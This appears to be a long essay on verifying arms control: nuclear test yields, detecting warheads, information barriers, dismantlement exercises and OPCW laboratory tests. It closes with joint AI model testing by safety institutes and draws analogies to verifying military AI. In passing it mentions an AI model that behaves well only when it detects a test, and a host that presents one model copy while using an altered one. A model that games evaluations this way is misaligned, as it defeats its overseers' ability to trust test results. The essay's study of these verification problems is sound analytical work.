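log₁₀ Y = (6.196 − 4.132) / 0.787 ≈ 2.622, so Y ≈ 419 kilotons.

A legal test would look nearly three times as large as the treaty allows. Some other published figures for the difference between the sites would make the error larger. Sykes reports a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock and about 0.4 to 0.5 overall. The overall figure is higher because most American tests took place in softer rock.

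| Difference between the sites, in magnitude units | How a 150-kiloton Soviet test reads on the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 361 kilotons |
| 0.351 | 419 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 483 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 648 kilotons |

Correcting for only part of the difference between the sites can also lead to a false accusation. If the true difference is 0.351 and the analyst allows for only 0.2, he would estimate the same test at 233 kilotons and could sincerely accuse Moscow of a serious violation.

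More measurements in Nevada would not have corrected the error in estimating Soviet yields, because the error came from the difference between the sites. An analyst could measure the yields of a hundred American explosions to within 1 percent and still misjudge the first Soviet one by the same factor. Similarly, repeating a test on a public AI model does not correct errors that come from the differences between that model and the military one.

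Distance is not the only problem either. Ringdal and Marshall studied 96 explosions at Shagan River and found that they needed different formulas for different parts of the site:

- south-west: mb = 0.9 log₁₀ Y + 4.17
- zone in between: mb = 0.9 log₁₀ Y + 4.10
- north-east: mb = 0.9 log₁₀ Y + 4.02

With the north-eastern formula, a 150-kiloton explosion in the south-west would appear to be 220 kilotons. Using the south-western formula for a 220-kiloton explosion in the north-east would hide a violation, because the estimate would be 150 kilotons. The site covers only a small corner of Kazakhstan, and before these studies an outsider might reasonably have treated it as one place.

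A method developed at one site can still work at another. Sykes and Ekstrom estimated 113 kilotons using formulas based on explosions elsewhere, corrected for the differences between the sites. Seismologists could estimate the correction because they had separate evidence of how strongly the rock under each site weakens seismic waves. Rivals would struggle to get such evidence about a secret AI model. Moscow could not stop seismic waves from Kazakhstan from reaching stations in Norway and Australia, but an army can keep every answer from its decision-support model to itself.

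### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

Sykes writes that as better calibration made yield estimates more precise, fewer Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, and the largest estimates came down. By his averages, five tests at Shagan River between 1976 and the middle of 1988 were above the limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. He judged all five consistent with compliance because the excess was within the method's uncertainty. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar conclusion.

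A country that tests just below the 150-kiloton limit can be expected to produce a few readings above it. Sykes's combined estimates were precise to within a factor of 1.14 on average, at 95 percent confidence. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 145-kiloton explosion would read above 150 about 30 percent of the time. Soviet yields clustered around 138 kilotons, so a handful of high readings did not prove cheating.

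The same uncertainty could have hidden a small violation. In November 1972, before the treaty, the Soviet Union conducted a test that it later announced as 165 kilotons, and Sykes's method estimated it at 154. He concedes that seismology could not reliably detect an excess of 10 percent or less over the limit. It could detect one as large as the explosion of July 1973, which he estimated at 193 kilotons. Whether that was good enough was the political question that the Office of Technology Assessment had described.

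### From the experiment to the treaty

On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective and "nonintrusive", and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The statement (Reagan Library, 1988) came out before anyone could have analysed the results fully, so it was as much a negotiating position as a scientific finding. The two governments agreed a new verification protocol in 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), it provided for measuring the yield of tests planned above 50 kilotons and for on-site inspection of those above 35. The Center links the experiments to the treaty's ratification, which it dates to 11 December 1990.

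By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October, so the Americans had no Soviet test on which to use their new rights. But unlike a demonstration alone, the protocol entitled each country to measure the other's future weapons tests, even if the host did not want to hold another demonstration.

The experiment is evidence that the method works and that both states can run it, at least for explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons. It is also good evidence that the method would work on later weapons tests, because these would happen at the same sites, in similar rock and often at similar yields. It does not show that either country measured or limited any other test, or what a government would do after finding that one of its own bombs had exceeded the limit.

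Even so, a single well-measured explosion could improve the formulas for estimating yield, and with them the estimates for Soviet tests that foreign stations had recorded since the 1960s. Ringdal and Marshall had been relying on one Soviet explosion from 1965, which dug a crater for a reservoir and which they estimated at 111 kilotons. If that figure was 10 percent too low, so were all their other estimates. They called verified yields from the negotiations "invaluable" for checking such work. Rivals who test a public AI model together would not get this benefit unless they already held years of records from each other's secret systems.

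Some participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said so in remarks quoted by the James Martin Center, and the Soviet weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin thought the trust between the teams was the most important result. The experiment began years of cooperation between the laboratories, and an AI demonstration might well have a similar benefit. But a scientist can be honest and still know nothing about what his government does elsewhere.

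### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The next experiment was an attempt to detect a nuclear warhead. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about whether anyone could verify a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, since a nuclear-armed missile can look like a conventional one. American officials feared that inspectors with radiation detectors would learn how the warheads were designed. They also argued that a navy could shield its warheads, move them below deck or leave them on shore.

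On 5 July 1989, the Soviet government invited scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, aboard the cruiser Slava in the Black Sea off Yalta. They brought a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays very precisely. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detailed enough measurement can identify it. The team put the detector on a missile launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and counted gamma rays for 20 minutes.

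In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report that the detector at the launcher found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. They calculated that it could probably have identified both from 4 metres away, nearly six times as far. A small detector at that distance receives only about a thirtieth as many gamma rays, so the signal at the launcher must have been well above the minimum needed for identification. They also found that such an inspection does not reveal detailed information about the warhead's design.

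Soviet specialists tried their own equipment on the same ship. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Soviet Navy detected the warhead with a neutron detector carried on a helicopter. This fits the estimate in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) that neutron or gamma counters can detect an ordinary, unshielded warhead from tens of metres away. Counting radiation from a helicopter is cruder than identifying uranium and plutonium from beside the launcher, but it covers a ship much faster.

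Detection was easy on the Slava because its launchers stood in the open above the deck, with no shielding around the warhead. The experiment did not test whether the detectors could find a deliberately hidden warhead, which would have been much harder. By standard absorption figures, a centimetre of lead stops all but about a millionth of the main gamma rays from uranium-235, although those from plutonium-239 penetrate better.

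The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method works, but only on an unshielded warhead at close range. It also showed that the Soviet Navy could operate its own detector. Unlike a test on a stand-in, it produced direct evidence about a weapon on a working warship (later renamed Moskva and since sunk in the Black Sea), because the launcher contained uranium and plutonium that day. But the Soviet Navy was already known to have nuclear missiles, and an inspector enforcing a limit would want to confirm that the other launchers and the rest of the fleet did not have them. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) cites the experiment as a case of detecting a real warhead.

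An army could do something similar with AI by letting a rival ask a fielded model a few dozen questions in an afternoon. The rival would learn something about the real system, but its findings would cover only the copy and the questions the host allowed.

### How an information barrier works

By the late 1990s the United States and Russia wanted to check nuclear material that was more sensitive than a single launcher. As Bukharin explains in *Russian and US technology development*, neither was willing to exchange classified technical information, so they looked to technology for a way to check the material without doing so.

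The most pressing case was a storage site at Mayak in Russia, which the United States was helping to build for up to 34 tons of plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, a Los Alamos paper, says that Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. The usual check is to measure the plutonium's radiation, but a full measurement could reveal its mass and precise composition, both of which Russia treated as secret.

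An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed yes-or-no answer. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes the Los Alamos version. The host places a sealed container among the detectors. Computers inside shielded cabinets calculate the secret figures, such as the mass of the plutonium, and another computer compares them with fixed thresholds. Only the yes-or-no results pass through the barrier to a display visible to the visitors. If someone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, a safety circuit cuts the power, which erases the data because the machine stores them only in temporary memory.

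The machine at Los Alamos answered six questions.

| Property | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | The detectors clearly find gamma rays typical of plutonium |
| Weapon-grade composition | There is less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | The object contains more than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | The plutonium dates from before 1997 |
| No oxide | The plutonium is not in the form of plutonium oxide |
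| Symmetry | No group of neutron detectors differs from the average by 15 percent or more |

The host declares beforehand that all six answers will be yes, so the visitors learn very little more from a successful measurement. However, the thresholds have to stay fixed. If the visitors knew that the mass was between 500 grams and 4.5 kilograms and could choose a new threshold for each measurement, they could halve the range each time and work out the mass to within about 4 grams after ten measurements.

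The host needs certification, meaning assurance that the equipment will not leak secrets, while the visitors need authentication, meaning assurance that its answers describe the object in front of them. These aims can conflict because the shielding that protects the secrets also stops the visitors from seeing what the equipment is doing. MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, compares the barrier to a series of shells around the secret data and points out that a shell that never opens is hard to authenticate. The equipment therefore needs an open mode, in which it measures harmless objects while visitors look inside.

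### What the Russians saw at Los Alamos

In June 1999, American specialists showed Russian and international experts an earlier version of the machine. It could be used to answer only three questions, and the United States had not certified it for use on secret objects. On 16 August 2000, the Russian delegation watched the new machine measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon.

The hosts first measured two objects that were not secret. One was an uneven stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240 for a weapon, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They used the machine's open mode, so the Russians could compare the results with what they knew. Then the hosts switched the machine to secure mode and measured the pit, and the machine confirmed the pit's declared properties. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the first two objects, the oxide, to be measured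 again, this time in secure mode. Finally, the hosts showed that the machine shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and let the Russians examine the equipment.

The second measurement of the oxide could expose a machine that a dishonest host had built to always give a passing result in secure mode. The oxide should fail the oxide test, so a pass would have revealed the deception. But the check would not have caught a machine that gave false results only when it detected the pit or received a hidden signal from its operator. AI testers face much the same difficulty with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

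To rule out such a trick, the Russians would have had to authenticate the machine thoroughly, for instance by examining its parts and programs themselves. White writes that the United States certified it for use at Los Alamos and documented it extensively "as if" Russia were going to authenticate it. The delegation saw how authentication might work but still depended on its hosts for the most important measurement.

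Even truthful answers would not have proved that the object was a pit, because someone could make a symmetrical piece of old, weapon-grade plutonium weighing more than 500 grams that would pass all six tests. To rule this out, the visitors would have needed other evidence, such as a record of where the container had been since the weapon was dismantled.

The demonstration supports the claims that the method works on three objects in an American laboratory and that the United States can run it there. It is also partial evidence that the United States tested a real weapon component, which a test on a stand-in could not provide. It included no containers from Mayak, although Mayak was the reason for building the machine. The physics would be the same at Mayak, but Russian security officials would have had to certify the equipment, and the Americans would have had to authenticate it in a Russian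 building.

Some of those steps were taken with a later machine, which Russian specialists built to a joint design and demonstrated in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. White says it was certified for use there and included features to help with authentication. Britain and Norway also developed an information barrier together, but tested it on stand-ins.

Between 2005 and 2008, American engineers tried a different approach, using ordinary commercial equipment and software wherever they could. Each side could buy such parts at random from a shop, which made it harder for the other to tamper with them in advance. But commercial products contain many functions that the measurement does not need, and manufacturers rarely publish their full designs. White found that commercial parts made the machine easier to build but harder to authenticate. The earlier machine at Los Alamos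 had run on small, simple computers, each with a program that would fit on a floppy disk.

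## Arms-control exercises that used stand-ins

In most joint exercises on dismantling nuclear weapons, the inspectors have handled a substitute because law or secrecy denied them access to the real weapon. Britain and Norway tracked a piece of radioactive cobalt, standing in for the core of a bomb, through a mock weapons plant. In 1967, American officers examined real and fake weapons and often could not tell them apart. Chemists who want to analyse samples for the international chemical weapons inspectorate must first find chemicals that another laboratory has planted.

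### Why Norway could not inspect a British warhead

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them, and Article II bars the others from seeking or accepting such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned the mass or shape of a British warhead's core, both governments might be in breach. Yet Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that a nuclear-armed state was disarming.

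Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described their first three years of work in a paper for a conference on the treaty. In early 2007, researchers from four Norwegian laboratories met staff from Britain's Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, joined as an independent observer. Three of its researchers later published their own account, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010).

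For the first two exercises the partners swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had decided to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", a non-nuclear state invited to verify the dismantling of one bomb. The host constantly has to decide what to hide, and the Norwegians had no real warhead secrets to reveal by accident. The exercises took place in Norway, in a mock laboratory that the planners put together from features any weapons complex might have. The "bomb" contained cobalt-60, a common radioactive source.

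### Following the cobalt

Luvania's inspectors first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on what they could do. They returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling, which took several days.

Torland let the inspectors in under managed access, a set of rules for admitting outsiders to a secret site. Guards checked their identities and took their phones and watches. The hosts covered sensitive objects with shrouds, marked off forbidden areas, and issued numbered notepads, which the hosts read before the inspectors left. The hosts also supplied all the equipment inside the secure area and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

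The inspectors did not see the bomb being taken apart. They saw sealed containers between one stage and the next, so they relied on a chain of custody, a continuous record meant to show that nobody had swapped or opened the object between checks. It worked roughly like this:

1. The inspectors swept the empty workshop for gamma rays and neutrons, to make sure that it held no hidden radioactive material. They looked for both because a shield that stops one may let the other through.
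2. They put seals on the inside of the workshop, to show up any secret opening.
3. An information barrier, which gives only a yes-or-no answer about a hidden object, checked the container that held the bomb.
4. After each stage of dismantling, the barrier checked the container that was supposed to hold the core. Ordinary detectors checked that the other containers were free of radioactivity before they left.
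5. The core's container received a new seal and spent each night in a secured store.
6. At the end, the inspectors swept the workshop again and the core went to a monitored store.

This is an argument by elimination. If one radioactive object goes in, one comes out, and nothing radioactive leaves by another route or stays behind, the object that comes out must be the one that went in. The argument fails if someone can open a seal or a wall unnoticed.

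The hosts supplied the seals, so they could have replaced a broken one with an identical copy. To guard against this, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue, applied it to each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they photographed it again and switched quickly between the two pictures on a screen, which made any change easy to spot.

Luvania's team reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. Torland's team was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets.

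### What went wrong

Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal properly, and applying and checking so many seals took a long time. They could not seal the shrouded tools that the hosts needed for the work, and a shroud might have hidden a shielded container. The inspectors later felt that they had rushed to finish when they should have stopped to think about how a host might cheat.

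The hosts had too few people to escort visitors and help with the inspection at the same time. At times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams had expected the first visit to settle most questions, but many details still needed negotiation before monitoring could begin.

The hosts noticed several moments when they might have diverted material or faked a reading. But they were playing an honest government, so the exercise did not measure how often the inspectors would have caught a dishonest one. It showed that two teams could carry out a long procedure together, and it exposed faults that nobody would have found on paper. An AI demonstration could be useful in the same way, since its organisers would also discover practical faults comparable to the peeling seals.

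A third exercise, in December 2010, went much worse for the inspectors. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), it took place at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site, in a building that Britain did not use for dismantling warheads. The British now played the hosts and were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The Norwegian inspectors had to understand a storage building and plan how to monitor it.

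The inspectors received no plans of the building, and the hosts described its purpose so vaguely that the two teams misunderstood each other. The hosts would not explain how the weapon container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal or a radiation detector would work on it. Rules on explosives and fire cut their time short. They left without fully understanding the building and never produced a suitable inspection plan.

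The partners had changed both the site and the hosts' instructions, so no one can say how much each contributed. Even so, the easier exercise was a poor guide to what inspectors would achieve at a working weapons site with a guarded host. Visitors who have had a smooth demonstration on a public AI model should expect a similar drop in what they can achieve if they ever work with a military one.

### Trust and confidence

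Both teams finished the 2009 exercise highly confident, although the two governments conceded in 2010 that the technology, procedures and security arrangements had "obvious weaknesses". The partners therefore ran six exercises with King's College London to find out where such confidence comes from. The participants were students from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt.

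The King's researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation of the other side's intentions. A government can have either without the other, for example when it distrusts a rival but is sure of catching any violation. Norway and the United Kingdom argued in 2015 that effective verification has to produce high confidence regardless of trust, and warned that inspectors may mistake their trust in the hosts for confidence in the process.

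Hosts and inspectors became friendlier during the 2009 exercise, as also happens in real inspections. In the partners' experience, inspectors became more confident when the host was helpful and less confident when its information was vague or inconsistent. These impressions can be misleading, because a dishonest host can also be helpful and an honest one may be vague for legal reasons.

The student exercises controlled the technical information and the human factors, and the researchers collected questionnaires, interviews and observations. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes the data as qualitative, so the exercises are better at showing how trust affects inspectors than at measuring the size of the effect. The project also led to a book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, by Bowen, Elbahtimy and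 colleagues. In his review, Brunts (2020) suggested that the gap between what inspectors can observe and what they must accept on trust may matter much more in real negotiations than in simulations.

### A machine that both sides could believe

At Los Alamos in 2000, Russian visitors had to rely largely on an American machine, which displayed six results. Britain and Norway designed their information barrier together and built a prototype in each country. Each prototype displayed one result, a green light if the gamma rays matched the declared material or a red light if they did not.

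Joint design makes authentication easier because the inspectors know what the machine should contain, but they still need to confirm that the machine in front of them matches the design. The partners built the machine from standard modules so that, if the inspectors asked, the host could swap any part for a spare and let them examine the original.

If the host supplies ten copies of a circuit board, the inspectors can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A host that has tampered with one copy escapes detection only if the inspectors pick that copy to use, a one-in-ten chance. If it has tampered with more than one, the inspectors will take apart at least one tampered copy. This assumes that they recognise tampering when they see it, which is hard with a modern chip.

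Certification, the host's assurance that the equipment will not leak secrets, limits what inspectors can examine after the measurement. They could inspect every module except the one that had processed the data, which is also the one a cheating host would most want to alter.

The partners wrote the software in two languages to see which version was easier to authenticate. One version used Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but a separate program has to translate it into machine instructions and might introduce something unwanted. The other used assembly code, which is close to machine instructions, so its translation is easier to check but the program is harder for a person to follow.

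In the 2009 exercise, the barrier gave a green light all four times. In the scenario, a green light meant weapon-grade plutonium, but the software was checking for cobalt-60. Cobalt-60 is much easier to identify because it emits two strong gamma rays that are hard to confuse with anything else. Recognising weapon-grade plutonium requires estimating the ratio of two plutonium isotopes from a far more crowded set of signals.

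The partners developed the machine to do this and tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012. They then modified it to make the results more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the improved analysis on standard plutonium samples. By 2015 the machine could recognise weapon-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they still called it a research tool and were working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field. The cobalt work had been useful preparation, but it could not have shown how accurately the machine would measure plutonium.

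In a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011, Britain and the United States found that authenticating equipment can also damage relations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises an account by two Los Alamos scientists. The monitoring team expected to decide how to authenticate the equipment, but the host team wanted an equal say because a badly handled check could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and refused to answer them, and the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

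The British and Norwegian teams had avoided this argument in 2009 by pretending that both sides had already approved the equipment. Rivals testing a public AI model on their own computers could largely avoid it too, but they would face it if they tested a secret model on the host's machines.

### Is it a real warhead?

A chain of custody can show that the object leaving the workshop is the one that went in, but not that it was a warhead to begin with. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, and Norway and the United Kingdom left it unsolved.

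Torland let a few inspectors see the outside of the bomb and handed over censored records of its dimensions, serial numbers and history. The green light suggested that the right material was inside. But, as with the machine at Los Alamos, plutonium that had never been in a weapon could pass the test, and a government could invent a history for it. Inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared, so if Torland would not state even a minimum mass for the core, the barrier could not check the mass.

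An AI model raises the same difficulty and is also easier to copy than a warhead. A dismantled warhead can no longer be used, but an army that presents one copy of a model can keep using an altered copy elsewhere.

#### Real and fake bombs in 1967

In the 1960s, the United States measured how well inspectors could recognise a real nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes a programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began in 1963 to find out whether arms-control measures were technically feasible. In the programme's Field Test 34, from June to October 1967, American inspectors followed 40 nuclear weapons and 32 fakes through four government plants. Almost all the inspectors were serving officers with some training in nuclear weapons or chemistry.

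The teams examined batches of ten real weapons and eight fakes, with each team working at one of four levels of access. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports their scores.

| What the inspectors could do | Real weapons they called real | Fakes they caught | Classified facts exposed during the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at, measure and weigh the weapon from outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
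| Also look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also use a neutron counter and a gamma-ray spectrometer | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray pictures | 95% | 62% | 112 |

At the lowest level, the teams were right 48 percent of the time. An inspector who called every object real would have been right 56 percent of the time, since ten of every 18 were real. With X-rays, teams would on average call about 12.5 objects in a batch real, and three of those, nearly a quarter, would be fakes, even though the teams had seen enough to expose 112 classified facts.

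The exact percentages depend on the test's design. The organisers told inspectors to call an object real unless they had a reason not to, which encouraged them to accept fakes. The organisers also designed some fakes to pass particular kinds of inspection, and expected inspectors to catch none at the lowest level and three-quarters at the highest. A government with more time could have built better fakes. In a later paper exercise, weapons specialists identified every object correctly once they had the equivalent of full access to the disassembly, though some were still only 99 percent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force.

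The secrets leaked in unexpected ways. Inspectors worked out the size of some weapon cores from empty shipping containers, which were not classified on their own. The length of an antenna on one weapon revealed the frequency of the radar that triggered it. A host preparing an AI demonstration would need people to look for similar clues, such as a file name or an unusual category in the grading scale.

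The inspectors did even worse when they analysed uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories. Plant staff secretly interfered with 187 steps of the analysis, for instance by swapping samples or altering instruments. The inspectors caught seven, most of them because of faulty equipment or a careless remark, as when a technician mentioned in front of them that somebody had changed part of an instrument the night before. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 deceptions it faced. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed a laboratory completely under their own control.

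#### Counting uranium instead

Before the test, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, doubted that it was worth holding. They wrote in *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) that nobody could be certain of identifying a real weapon "short of firing the devices", which they considered neither acceptable nor sensible.

They also explained why this might not matter. Washington had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to peaceful uses if Moscow transferred 40,000. The American government had decided it did not need to know whether the destroyed weapons were real, as long as the agreed amounts of material arrived. Inspectors could weigh and analyse the uranium, preferably in their own laboratory, and ignore where it came from.

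This is a clever workaround, and negotiators should look for others like it. But it works because the aim was to reduce the supply of bomb material, which a government can hand over. A government that promises to test its military AI has nothing comparable to hand over, because its rival wants to know what happened to one particular model.

### More countries, same unsolved problem

Since 2015 Britain has worked with larger groups of countries. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a history of British research on verification, covers two of these groups, the Quad (Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States) and the much larger International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The Quad held an exercise called LETTERPRESS in 2017 at a British air force base in Suffolk. RUSI's *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* (2020) includes a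 photograph from a British exercise with the same partners in Suffolk in 2017.

France and Germany organised the NuDiVe exercises in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. Participants divided into hosts and inspectors and tried to maintain a chain of custody in an invented country. According to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, the exercise demonstrated that states with and without nuclear weapons could help to create a credible disarmament process. It is good evidence that specialists from many countries can learn and carry out the procedure. But because the participants were friendly and the country was invented, it could not show whether a real nuclear power would accept the procedure.

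Technical gaps also remained. Plans for the partnership's third phase, reproduced by Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, still included work on information barriers and on detecting nuclear material. Foreign inspectors have yet to monitor the dismantling of a real warhead. States have trained people and tested equipment for such an inspection through more than 15 years of exercises, but none of them has agreed to one.

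### An American demonstration in Beijing

Unlike most of these partners, the United States and China were neither allies nor on good terms when their nuclear laboratories began talks in 1994. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. In July 1998, scientists from the two countries demonstrated equipment for protecting and tracking nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing.

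The subject was a good choice because both governments wanted to keep plutonium away from thieves, and a camera or a lock on a storeroom reveals little about warheads. The Americans hoped the Chinese would use such methods more widely, but a demonstration at a civilian institute could not show the Americans what happened at weapons sites. There was interest in going further, and at a seminar in Shanghai that autumn, Filarowski (1998), in *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*, discussed simulated inspections that the two countries could hold jointly under the nuclear test ban.

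The cooperation broke down the following year, after a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon secrets. Beijing denied the accusation, but contacts between the weapons laboratories became impossible to defend in Washington. The success of the equipment in the Beijing storeroom, which had not caused the dispute, did not protect the programme.

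In 2005 the two countries held another demonstration at the same institute, at a cost of $6 million. TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005) reported that the American official Linton Brooks told reporters it was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in China. He may have meant the first to combine so many technologies, but the remark suggests that the 1998 event had made little impression. TerraDaily also reported that the two militaries had no nuclear relationship at the time.

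A joint AI test could end the same way. Accusations about stolen models or chips are already common between Washington and Beijing, and one espionage case could cast suspicion on every engineer who took part. If the organisers publish the procedure and results as they go, at least the technical work will survive a political break.

### Chemists who must find the planted chemical

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has gone further than the nuclear exercises. It relies on a network of national laboratories to analyse samples from its investigations. Before joining, a laboratory must pass a test on samples whose contents the organisers already know.

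One laboratory prepares samples, such as soil or water, and adds small amounts of chemicals relevant to the convention. The participating laboratories receive the samples without a list of their contents and have 15 days to identify the chemicals and report their evidence. Another laboratory helps mark the results. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there, because in a real case that error could lead to a false accusation against a government.

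To qualify, a laboratory must earn at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It must then keep taking part to retain its status. Requiring three good results makes it harder to qualify by luck. A laboratory with a 60 percent chance of doing well enough in each test would have only about a 22 percent chance of qualifying after three, while one with a 95 percent chance in each would have about an 86 percent chance.

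The tests are good evidence that the method works and that a particular laboratory can carry it out. If American and Chinese AI testers used models with planted faults, they could likewise limit later joint work to teams with a good record.

The chemists then apply the same skills to real cases. Laboratories from the network found sarin in samples that United Nations investigators had collected after the 2013 attack at Ghouta in Syria. In 2018 they confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in Salisbury. The OPCW typically sends portions of a sample to at least two laboratories, so that one laboratory's mistake or dishonesty is less likely to decide the result.

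Getting those samples to the laboratories was a separate task from the proficiency tests. Investigators had to reach the site or the victims, collect the material and keep it under their control on the way. In Salisbury they could do this because the British government had invited them. No country has invited foreign investigators to collect its military AI models, so a similar scheme for AI would qualify testers without giving them access to secret models.

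A laboratory's success is also not evidence of how its government behaves. Russia has had laboratories in the OPCW network, and Britain holds Russia responsible for the Salisbury attack, which Russia denies. The Russian chemists' test scores could not help settle that dispute, because they showed only that the chemists could recognise a chemical weapon when given a sample.

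## Joint AI tests by safety institutes and by competing companies

Since 2024 several friendly governments have tested AI models together, and in 2025 two competing companies tested each other's models. The governments worked through their AI safety institutes, public bodies that study advanced AI's risks and test models for them. These governments had few secrets to protect from one another, and the models were civilian. Even so, competent teams testing the same model sometimes got quite different results, and an American and a Chinese team should expect such differences too.

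### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results in time for its first meeting, in San Francisco. The teams chose public benchmarks on which good models already scored well, because they were more interested in learning how to test together than in evaluating Llama.

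One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Another, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short texts. Some questions have no answer in the text, so testers can see whether the model invents one. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

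| Team | School maths, correct answers | Reading test, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together to find the cause of the gap in maths. They traced it to the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted its final answers. The correction changed Singapore's marks on about 83 of the standard test's 1,319 problems, although the model was the same throughout. A team working alone might never have noticed the error, since 89.9 percent is a plausible score.

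A smaller gap remained between the British and American scores. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match one standard error for a test of this size. The difference of 1.6 points is therefore

1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The institutes called the corrected results "aligned", which is fair enough for school maths. Two armies that had agreed on a failure rate below 1 percent could not shrug off a difference of 1.6 points.

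The teams had deliberately caused the differences on the reading test. The British team gave Llama basic instructions and no examples, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team also gave no examples, but told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. If the pass mark had been 80, Llama would have passed with the American setup but not with the British one.

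Rivals could avoid this by fixing the instructions in advance, as the protocol sketched earlier would require. But if they agreed on poor instructions, both teams would get the same misleading score. The Network addressed this problem by reporting a range of results from different instructions, which takes longer but gives more information about the model.

Sharing code and logs was easy for allies using public questions. An American military team might refuse to share them if its grading software came from a classified project, and then nobody could find an error like Singapore's. Both sides would do better to write new software for the exercise.

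### The same questions in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), does not list the United States among the participants.

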